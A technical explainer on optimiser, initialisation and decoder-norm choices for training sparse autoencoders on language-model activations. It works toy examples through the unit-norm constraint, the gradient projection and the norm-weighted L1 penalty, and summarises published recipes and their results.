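# Optimiser, initialisation and decoder-norm settings for training sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

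## What a sparse autoencoder learns and which settings its training needs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to help researchers interpret a larger one, usually a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of those directions have a recognisable subject. In the same study, one direction responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

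A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a single hidden layer, whose units are called latents. Training it requires choosing a learning rate, the optimiser's constants, the starting weights, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how fast to raise it, and a rule that fixes the scale of the dictionary. Bad choices leave much of the dictionary unused. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at OpenAI with up to 16 million latents. In test runs without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents stopped firing altogether.

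### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let d be the length of the activation vector and m the number of latents, also called the dictionary width. Each latent has a row in the encoder, which detects a direction, and a column in the decoder, which writes one. For an activation vector x the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc is an m × d matrix, W_dec is a d × m matrix, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, or biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector f holds the m latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training lowers the loss

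L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty (the sum of the latent activations) multiplied by a sparsity coefficient λ that the researcher sets.

A toy SAE with d = 2, m = 3, λ = 0.2 and b_dec = 0 shows the arithmetic. Its input is a token's activation vector, x = (1.2, 1.6).

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder column | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
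|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Only latent 3 fires. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), which misses x by (0.06, 0.08), so the squared error is 0.01. The penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39.

Latents 1 and 2 could also reconstruct the same vector perfectly, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, so the single latent gives a lower loss. The L1 term also pulls every activation below its correct value, an effect known as shrinkage. An activation of exactly 2.0 on latent 3 would reproduce x without error, but the loss would be 0.40, slightly more than the 0.39 at an activation of 1.9. Shrinkage is severe with λ = 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan,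 Conmy and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with this setting, in which an SAE with one latent reconstructs a value of 1 as 1/2.

### Why many latents, and why few at a time

The case for a wide dictionary rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can fit in more if it lets them overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain that this works only when each concept is rarely active, because interference between many overlapping directions active at once would cancel the gain. A dictionary meant to recover those concepts needs more columns than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries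 with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

The decomposition is not unique, because there are more columns than dimensions. In the toy SAE, x equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8), but it also equals 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), and infinitely many other mixtures. The L1 sparsity penalty favours the first, which uses latent 3 alone, because it has the smallest L1 cost of all the non-negative mixtures that give x exactly.

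The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, gives the typical range in the literature as 20 to 200. Because L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient, so training uses the L1 penalty instead.

### The scale freedom

The substitute has a loophole. L0 ignores how large an activation is and L1 does not, and the SAE has a free choice of how to divide a latent's contribution between its activation and its decoder column. For any positive c,

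f_i · w_i = (f_i / c) · (c · w_i)

where f_i is the activation of latent i and w_i its decoder column. The encoder can produce the smaller activation by dividing its row and bias by c, because ReLU passes a positive factor straight through.

With c = 10 in the toy SAE, the activation of latent 3 falls from 1.9 to 0.19 and its decoder column grows from (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8). The reconstruction is still (1.14, 1.52), and L0 is unchanged because the latent fires on the same tokens. However, the L1 penalty drops from 0.38 to 0.038, which reduces the loss from 0.39 to 0.048. Repeating the rescaling drives the penalty towards zero without making the code sparser. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore needs a rule about decoder scale. The two common rules are to hold every decoder column at length 1 or to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

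### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

The design above is the ReLU SAE. Later designs mostly change the function that turns the encoder's raw output into activations. Suppose the raw values for three latents are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.9. A ReLU SAE keeps all three. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest, 1.9. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 0.9 and 1.9 unchanged and sets 0.3 to zero.

Gao and colleagues used the TopK function because it fixes L0 at k directly. The loss is then the squared error alone, with no λ to tune and no L1 penalty to cause shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the average at k latents per token across a batch but lets the number vary between tokens.

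In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with a penalty on L0 itself, the number of active latents. This count has no useful gradient, so they used straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient during backpropagation. Penalising the count also closes the loophole described in the previous section, because shrinking an activation that stays above zero does not reduce the penalty.

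### Dead latents

A latent that fires on no token in a batch contributes nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so the ordinary loss gives no gradient to its encoder row or decoder column. If this continues, the latent can recover only through changes elsewhere, for instance in the shared bias b_dec. Researchers call a latent dead when it has not fired for a long stretch of data, often 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

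There are two common ways to revive dead latents. Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, periodically reinitialises them so that their encoder rows point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, trains the dead latents with the highest raw values to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the length of the window. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, reports that dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss, and that these latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive.

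### What Adam does with the gradient

Nearly all published SAEs use the optimiser Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed for large problems with noisy or sparse gradients. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight θ. With g for the current gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, each step computes

u ← β₁u + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · û / (√v̂ + ε)

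Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam corrects them to û = u / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

β₁ controls how far back the first average, the momentum, reaches. At the usual value of 0.9 it covers roughly the last ten gradients, which smooths out noise and keeps the weight moving in a consistent direction. β₂, usually 0.999, does the same for the average of the squared gradient, over roughly the last thousand steps. Dividing the momentum by the square root of this second average cancels the size of the gradient. On the first step û = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. The learning rate is therefore close to the distance a weight moves per step when its gradients are consistent. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss can jump or diverge, and if it is too low, training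 takes longer than it should.

The small constant ε keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero when v̂ is near zero. It noticeably affects only weights with tiny gradients. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight whose gradient stays at 10⁻⁴ moves by almost the full learning rate at each step, and one whose gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ moves by half of it.

Adam can take large steps on the weights of latents that rarely fire. While a latent is inactive for a long time, Adam's running averages of the gradient (u) and squared gradient (v) decay almost to zero. When the latent next fires, with gradient g, u becomes about 0.1g and v about 0.001g², so u/√v has a size of about 3.2. That single batch moves the weight by about three times the learning rate, and the weight keeps moving in the same direction for several more steps while the momentum fades. Kingma and Ba wrote that Adam's constants typically need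 little tuning, but an SAE is an unusual case because it has thousands or millions of latents that seldom fire.

### How researchers judge a run

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured metric for judging whether an SAE was working, but did not find a satisfactory one. In practice, people report several metrics.

The most common is the squared error at a fixed L0. Gao and colleagues normalise it by dividing by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the baseline. Another is the share of cross-entropy recovered. Cross-entropy is the language model's own loss at predicting the next token, and the test is to run the model with x̂ substituted for x:

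recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_original)

H_zero is the model's loss with the activation vector replaced by zeros. If the original loss were 3.0, the loss with the SAE 3.2 and the loss with zeros 8.0, the SAE would recover 96%. Such percentages make SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

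The share of dead latents is a third measure. Stability has two forms. Training stability is whether a run proceeds without loss spikes or divergence. Cross-seed stability is how much two runs that differ only in their random seed learn the same latents. A run can be smooth and still produce a dictionary that a second run would not reproduce. A direction that recurs across seeds is not necessarily meaningful either. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half of his latents almost never fired and that nearly all of these shared one encoder direction. The same direction appeared under other seeds, and he could not interpret it.

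The total training loss is a poor basis for comparing runs that use different values of λ. With the same weights and token, the toy SAE has a loss of 0.39 at λ = 0.2 and 0.20 at λ = 0.1. Squared error alone is also a poor basis unless the runs have the same L0, because a run with a weaker penalty uses more latents and so reconstructs more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues advise training each method at several sparsities and comparing the whole curves. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare squared error across dictionary widths, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, also ask that comparisons record the lengths of the decoder columns, because these change the scale of the activations.

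Even a fair comparison of losses doesn't show whether the latents mean anything. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues give, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own direction, but nobody would learn anything from it. A more common failure is feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for mammals and another for pigs. A token about a pig should activate both, but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent. The code is then sparser and the reconstruction is as good, but the mammal latent fires on every mammal except pigs.

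Karvonen and colleagues measured how often lower error fails to come with better latents, using more than 200 SAEs and eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, but were substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. That result compares architectures, and lower error from a better learning rate may well be less likely to come with worse latents. It is still a reason to treat a small gain in reconstruction as evidence about optimisation first, and about interpretability only when someone has also tested the latents.

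## Fixing decoder columns at unit length: Anthropic's 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic held every decoder column at length 1 so that their SAEs could not lower the L1 penalty just by rescaling. The idea comes from sparse coding, a 1990s model of the visual cortex that fits a dictionary to images under the same kind of penalty. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (Jiang and de la Iglesia, 2021) describes the classic procedure as a gradient step on the dictionary followed by rescaling each column to length 1.

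Classic sparse coding takes plain gradient steps, which depend only on the current gradient. Adam's running averages also include past gradients, and rescaling the columns does not change those averages. Bricken and colleagues therefore added a second operation that removes part of the gradient before Adam uses it.

### The full recipe

The training settings of the 2023 SAEs were as follows.

| Setting | Choice |
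|---|---|
| Data | 250 tokens from each of 40 million text passages, shuffled, with no repeats |
| Batch size | 8,192 activation vectors |
| Length of training | 1 million steps, or about 8 billion vectors |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Starting weights | PyTorch's default random initialisation, with encoder and decoder untied |
| Decoder bias | Starts at the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the others) |
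| Decoder columns | Length 1, with the parallel part of the gradient removed |
| Dead latents | Resampled at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 |

The paper's sparsity coefficients are on an unusual scale because Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector but summed the L1 penalty over the latents. Anyone using one of their values of λ with a summed squared error has to multiply it by 512.

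Resampling keeps the decoder columns at unit length. At each of the four checks, the team found the dead latents, those that had not fired for 12,500 steps, and measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs. For each dead latent they drew one of those inputs, with probability proportional to the square of its loss, and rescaled it to length 1 to make the new decoder column. They pointed the new encoder row in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first. They also reset Adam's running averages for every weight they had changed. Resampling still caused spikes in the loss, and training diverged if they did it too often.

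Anthropic compared several learning rates and found that lower ones gave a lower total loss, provided training ran long enough. Reducing the rate during training brought no further gain.

The paper has no rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) of these changes. The team introduced the changes at different stages of the project, and the changes can interact, so they offered intuition and anecdotal evidence instead. They listed the changes in rough order of importance. The shared bias comes first and the correction for Adam comes last, after untied weights, resampling and the learning rate.

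### One training step

Let w be a decoder column of length 1 and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The gradient has two parts. The radial part, (g·w)w, is parallel to the column and would change its length. The tangent part, g − (g·w)w, is at right angles to the column and changes its direction. Each training step then works like this:

1. Backpropagation computes g.
2. The training code subtracts the radial part, which leaves g − (g·w)w.
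3. Adam updates its two running averages with this tangent gradient and moves w.
4. The training code divides w by its new length.

The team's first version left out the projection and only reset every column to length 1 after Adam's step. Adding the projection gave what they call a "small but real reduction in total loss", though they do not give a figure.

### What goes wrong without the projection

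Rescaling undoes the change in the column's length, but the radial gradient that caused it stays in Adam's moving averages. This matters under an L1 penalty because the radial part keeps the same sign and so doesn't average out.

The toy SAE from the previous section shows why. Latent 3 has the decoder column (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.9, and its reconstruction misses x by (0.06, 0.08). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the column is

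g = −2 × 1.9 × (0.06, 0.08) = (−0.228, −0.304) = −0.38 × (0.6, 0.8)

All of this gradient is radial, and Adam moves against it, so the step lengthens the column. This happens because shrinkage makes the activation too small, and a longer column would compensate.

The same thing happens in a full-sized SAE. Let f be a latent's activation and r = x − x̂ the reconstruction error, so that g = −2f·r on each token. Suppose training has reached a point where scaling the latent's encoder row and bias up or down no longer reduces the loss. Averaged over tokens, this means

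average of (−2f(w·r) + λf) = 0

and therefore

average of g·w = −λ × (average of f)

In the toy SAE this gives −0.2 × 1.9 = −0.38, as above. The average radial gradient always has the same sign and persists while the constraint holds, even after the encoder has settled, so momentum preserves it.

The unwanted part also affects the column's direction, because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own running average. Suppose the toy column also has a small tangent gradient of (0.08, −0.06). The full gradient is then (−0.148, −0.364). On its first step, Adam moves each entry by the learning rate, opposite to the sign of that entry's gradient. The learning rate here is 0.1, to make the effect visible.

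| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient given to Adam | (−0.148, −0.364) | (0.08, −0.06) |
| Adam's first step | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Column after the step | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9) |
| Length after the step | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Column after rescaling | (0.614, 0.789) | (0.486, 0.874) |

According to the tangent gradient, the first entry should shrink and the second should grow. With the projection, the first entry falls from 0.6 to 0.486. Without it, the column turns the wrong way and the first entry rises to 0.614.

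The radial part also distorts Adam's average of squared gradients. If the gradients stayed at these values, Adam's denominator would be 1.9 times too large for the first entry and about 6 times too large for the second, so Adam would take smaller steps than the tangent gradient alone would justify.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage because the radial direction is one of only two. In 512 dimensions, a gradient pointing at random would have, on average, only 1/512 of its squared length in the radial direction. Only the steady push from the penalty is likely to matter much, which probably explains why Bricken and colleagues found the gain to be small.

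### Why the column still needs rescaling

Removing the radial gradient does not keep the column at length 1. Suppose w is again (0.6, 0.8) and the tangent gradient is (0.8, −0.6). The two are at right angles, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it is proportional to (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with w is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the step is no longer at right angles to the column.

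Adam subtracts the step, which takes the column to (0.6 − η, 0.8 + η), where η is the learning rate. The new squared length is

(0.6 − η)² + (0.8 + η)² = 1 + 0.4η + 2η²

With η = 0.1, the squared length is 1.06. A plain gradient step would also leave the unit circle, because the tangent line moves away from the circle, but the squared length would then be only 1 + η² = 1.01. The term 0.4η arises because Adam scales each entry separately, and at small learning rates it causes most of the drift.

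Momentum also moves the columns away from unit length. Adam's running average includes gradients from earlier steps, which were perpendicular to the column's direction at the time. Once the column has turned, those older gradients have a small component along it. Each of these errors is tiny at a realistic learning rate, but the 2023 recipe runs for a million steps, so the training code rescales the columns after every step.

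### Normalising inside the forward pass

Another way to enforce the constraint is to build it into the decoder. The training code stores a vector p of any length for each latent and uses w = p/‖p‖ as the decoder column whenever it computes a reconstruction. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) train SAEs this way in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. They use a separate SAE for each attention head's queries, the vectors that determine which tokens the head draws information from. They divide by max(‖p‖, γ), where γ is a small constant, to avoid dividing by zero.

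This method needs no separate projection. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the stored vector is

(1/‖p‖) × (g − (g·w)w)

which is the tangent gradient divided by the length of p. Backpropagation therefore removes the radial part automatically, except for a vector shorter than γ. Jiang and de la Iglesia connect the unit-norm constraint to weight normalisation, an older technique that represents a weight vector as a direction multiplied by a separate length. Fixing that length at 1 gives the constraint.

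The stored vector can still change length. In the example above, p would move to (0.5, 0.9) and keep its length of 1.03, while the decoder would use (0.486, 0.874). A longer p has a lower effective learning rate, because Adam moves each entry by about the same amount whatever the length of p. A vector of length 2 therefore turns only about half as far per step as a vector of length 1. Steps along the tangent tend to lengthen p, so the columns may turn more and more slowly as training goes on. Rescaling the stored column to length 1 after each step avoids this.

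### OpenAI's test of the constraint

A ReLU SAE needs some rule about column length, but a TopK SAE can train with or without the unit-length constraint. Gao and colleagues tested the constraint on a TopK SAE with about 128,000 latents and k = 32, trained on activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They describe the normalisation as optional for TopK SAEs, but kept it because it slightly improved the squared error.

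The equation for the average radial gradient helps explain why the constraint does no harm here. With λ = 0, the average is zero once the encoder's scale has settled, so rescaling the columns no longer counteracts a consistent gradient from the loss. It is less clear why the constraint would help, but it may make a single learning rate suit all the columns. If their lengths were free to vary, Adam would rotate short columns faster than long ones.

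The effect was modest, and the evidence for it is limited because the test covered only one language model, one dictionary width and one value of k. The test also covered only the rescaling. Gao and colleagues projected away the radial gradient too, citing the interaction with Adam, but did not test the projection separately in their training ablations. The main support for the projection is therefore the mechanism and the brief report by Bricken and colleagues.

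Other researchers have adopted the constraint as standard practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs with decoder columns of exactly unit length. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) used both the rescaling and the projection to train SAEs that send each activation vector to one of several smaller TopK SAEs.

The constraint had a much larger effect on the sparse coding variational autoencoders that Jiang and de la Iglesia trained on small patches of natural images. The encoders in these models output a probability distribution for each latent instead of a single value. Fixing the decoder columns at unit length reduced the number of nearly inactive latents from 296 to 76, out of 450, and the mean squared error from 0.00875 to 0.00769. In the unconstrained model, the inactive latents had extremely short decoder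 columns. A short column weakens the gradient that reaches the encoder through it, so a latent that starts to fade may have trouble recovering. Fixing the length at 1 prevents this. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to SAEs on language models, because these models were trained on images, sample their latents randomly and use a different sparsity term.

### Failures in wide dictionaries

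Six months after the 2023 paper, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that SAEs trained with the paper's recipe and large values of m frequently had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents. The team gives no figures for these failures and asks readers to treat the report's results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

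The team's new recipe let the column lengths vary and included them in the L1 penalty. Anthropic believed this was the most important change, but the team also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised λ gradually at the start of training, clipped large gradients, reduced the learning rate towards the end and stopped resampling. They no longer subtracted the decoder bias from the input, and they used smaller batches. They say they had not ablated every decision, so their comparison cannot show how much of the trouble the unit-norm constraint caused.

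Results from OpenAI suggest that the unit-length constraint does not cause dead latents by itself. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents and unit-length columns, and only 7% of its latents were dead. It used TopK, the AuxK loss, and encoder and decoder directions that matched at initialisation. Their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small were closer to the 2023 recipe, combining unit-length columns with an L1 penalty and resampling. These also had few dead latents, although they were much narrower. Bricken and colleagues had linked dead latents to other settings, including too high a learning rate, too small a batch size and too many training steps.

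The constraint is not an obvious cause of the near-duplicates either. In the toy SAE, two latents that share the column (0.6, 0.8) and have activations of 0.9 and 1.0 give the same reconstruction as one latent at 1.9, with the same L1 penalty of 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. The penalty therefore does not discourage duplicates, even when it accounts for column length. Resampling could also produce near-duplicates, because it draws new columns from the inputs with the highest loss. If thousands of latents are dead at once, many of them could restart in almost the same direction.

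## Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder norm: Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

The change that Anthropic considered the most important in its April 2024 recipe was to the sparsity penalty. Tom Conerly and four colleagues let each decoder column take any length and multiplied the latent's activation by that length:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖w_i‖

Here f_i is again the activation of latent i and w_i its decoder column.

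With the new penalty, the SAE can no longer lower its sparsity loss by shrinking a latent's activations and scaling up its decoder vector to match. Rescaling latent 3 of the toy SAE by a factor of 10 cut the plain L1 penalty to 0.038, but the norm-weighted penalty stays at 0.2 × 0.19 × 10 = 0.38. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore call it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

### Why both rules have the same minima

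The norm-weighted loss looks like a new objective, but for a ReLU SAE it is the old one written differently. Take any SAE with free column lengths. Let a_i be the encoder row of latent i, b_i its encoder bias and ℓ_i = ‖w_i‖ the length of its column. Now build a second SAE with

a_i′ = ℓ_i a_i

b_i′ = ℓ_i b_i

w_i′ = w_i / ℓ_i

and the same decoder bias. Every column of the second SAE has length 1. ReLU passes a positive factor straight through, so the activations of the second SAE are

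g_i = ReLU(ℓ_i (a_i·x + b_i)) = ℓ_i f_i

The two SAEs give the same reconstruction, because g_i w_i′ = ℓ_i f_i · w_i / ℓ_i = f_i w_i for every latent. Their penalties are also equal, because the plain L1 penalty of the second is λ Σ g_i = λ Σ f_i ‖w_i‖. The norm-weighted loss of the first SAE therefore equals the unit-norm L1 loss of the second on every input.

Conversely, an SAE with unit-length columns is already a norm-weighted SAE in which every ℓ_i is 1, and its loss is the same under both rules. The lowest achievable loss is therefore identical, and the conversion turns a best solution under one rule into a best solution under the other. A column of length zero can't be rescaled to unit length, but its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, just like a unit-norm latent that never fires.

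With unconstrained decoder norms, each solution has infinitely many equivalent copies, one for every way of dividing scale between encoder and decoder. Apart from this rescaling, the norm-weighted penalty has the same solutions as the ordinary L1 penalty with unit-norm decoder columns. If training with the norm-weighted penalty gives a better SAE, the reason must be the path the optimiser takes.

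The equivalence fails if the loss also penalises the weights, for example by adding the squared lengths of all encoder rows and decoder columns. With free lengths, rescaling a latent makes this penalty smallest when its row and column are equally long, where it equals 2‖a_i‖‖w_i‖. With unit-length columns, the decoder term is constant and only ‖a_i‖² varies. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out that the unit-norm constraint neutralises such a penalty on the decoder, so the same coefficient may behave differently with and without the constraint. Anthropic's recipe uses no weight decay, so the equivalence holds there.

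### Folding the lengths into the encoder

Unconstrained column lengths make the trained SAE harder to interpret, because two latents with the same activation can contribute very different amounts to the reconstruction. Conerly and his colleagues treat f_i‖w_i‖ as a latent's real activation. After training, they apply the conversion above, known as folding, to get an SAE with unit-length columns and identical predictions.

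The toy SAE shows the effect. Suppose training had left latent 3 with a column of length 0.1.

| | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Activation on x | Decoder column | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before folding | (6, 8) | −1 | 19 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.38 |
| After folding | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.38 |

Both versions reconstruct x as (1.14, 1.52). Folding needs no data and no further training, so it takes almost no compute even for an SAE with millions of latents.

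### Why the columns need no projection

Under the unit-norm constraint, the L1 penalty causes a steady radial gradient on each column, which the 2023 recipe has to project away. The norm-weighted penalty removes the cause. The gradient of the loss with respect to a column is now

−2f r + λf · w/‖w‖

where r = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. The second term comes from the penalty and pushes the column to become shorter.

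For latent 3 of the toy SAE, the first term is −0.38 × (0.6, 0.8), as before. The second is 0.2 × 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = 0.38 × (0.6, 0.8), which cancels the first exactly.

The same cancellation happens in a full-sized SAE once the encoder's scale has settled. With free column lengths, the condition for that becomes

average of (−2f(w·r) + λf‖w‖) = 0

Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the average radial gradient on the column, which is therefore also zero. Adam's momentum no longer accumulates a radial component that the training code has to remove, so the code can drop both the projection and the rescaling.

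The loss doesn't fix the column lengths at any particular value, however. Rescaling a latent leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients have to satisfy

w·∇w = a·∇a + b·∇b

where ∇w, ∇a and ∇b are the gradients for the column, the encoder row and the encoder bias. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, this identity keeps ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² − b² constant throughout training. A column could then grow only if its encoder row or bias grew as well. Adam breaks the rule, because it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's own running average. The lengths therefore depend on where training starts and on the path it takes.

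### Short columns turn faster

At a given learning rate η, Adam turns a short column further per step than a long one. Each of the column's d entries moves by about η when the gradients are consistent, so the whole step has a length of about η√d. If the step is nearly at right angles to the column, the column turns by about

η√d / ‖w‖ radians

Anthropic gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ as a reasonable default learning rate and 0.1 as a reasonable starting length for the decoder vectors. With d = 512, as in the 2023 experiments, the step length is √512 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0011.

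| Column length | Turn per step | Steps to turn through a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 radians (0.06°) | about 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 radians (0.65°) | about 140 |

The last column of the table assumes that every step turns the decoder column the same way, so it gives the fastest possible case.

The calculation also assumes that every entry moves by about one learning rate. This is reasonable early in training, when the gradients mostly keep the same sign from batch to batch. Later, the gradients change sign more often and partly cancel in Adam's momentum. If they were pure noise, a typical entry would move by only about 0.23 of the learning rate at β₁ = 0.9, and both angles would shrink in proportion.

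The tenfold ratio between the two columns does not depend on this assumption. The shorter column is paired with a larger activation, so its gradient is ten times larger, but Adam normalises away this difference and moves both columns by the same distance. Under plain gradient descent, the short column would turn a hundred times faster than the long one.

Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴ would make a unit-length column turn just as fast, but it would also speed up the encoder. The encoder and decoder lengths are linked. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that an SAE with one latent and no biases or penalty can reconstruct perfectly only if the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column, a·w, is 1. A column of length 0.1 then needs an encoder row of length at least 10, and a row of length 10 turns ten times more slowly than one of length 1. Letting the lengths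 vary therefore acts like giving each latent separate learning rates for its encoder and decoder.

The faster turning may not last long. Anthropic starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so at a starting length of 0.1 the product a·w is 0.01. As a latent becomes the only one representing a direction, the product has to rise towards 1. If row and column grew equally, both would end up at length 1 and the column would turn no faster than in the 2023 recipe. At 0.0011 per step, growing from 0.1 to 1 takes at least 800 steps, a small part of a run of 200,000. Faster turning could still matter during this early growth, because that is when the random starting columns have furthest to turn. Anthropic gives no column lengths from during or after training, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been confirmed by measurement.

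### What Anthropic measured

The new recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training. Anthropic therefore stopped resampling, which had not improved the loss in the new setup. The loss fell consistently as the dictionary became wider, and Anthropic trained SAEs with single-digit millions of latents without problems. They saw the same pattern across language models of several sizes, on both the residual stream and the MLP activations (the outputs of the neurons inside a layer).

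The published figures come from small models with one or four layers. All the runs used 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors. This totals about 819 million vectors, about a tenth of the 8 billion in the 2023 recipe.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
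| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

These figures show that the recipe works over a wide range of sparsities, but not how much it improved on the old one, because Anthropic published no matching runs with unit-length columns. The same λ also gives different sparsities in different places, with L0 ranging from 33 to 70 at λ = 5. This happens even though Anthropic rescales every dataset to an average vector length of √d so that λ has the same meaning across models of different sizes.

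The team judged changes mainly by the total loss. They generally favoured any change that consistently lowered it by at least 1%, or that simplified training at roughly equal loss. The norm-weighted penalty could qualify as a simplification, since it removes two operations from every step. It could also qualify by lowering the loss, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from it and how much from the recipe's other changes.

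L0 was a less reliable guide in these experiments. In some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. A small difference in L0 between two penalties would therefore be weak evidence that one was better.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train the same ReLU SAE under both rules with everything else held fixed. Such a test would be unusually easy to interpret because the two losses are equivalent. At the same λ and on the same data, the run with the lower loss would be the better optimised one.

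The closest comparison comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used Gated SAEs, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents fire and another determines how strongly. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. With the original loss, which had a plain L1 penalty, they needed resampling to train effectively. With the norm-weighted penalty, they no longer needed it to avoid dead latents, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar.

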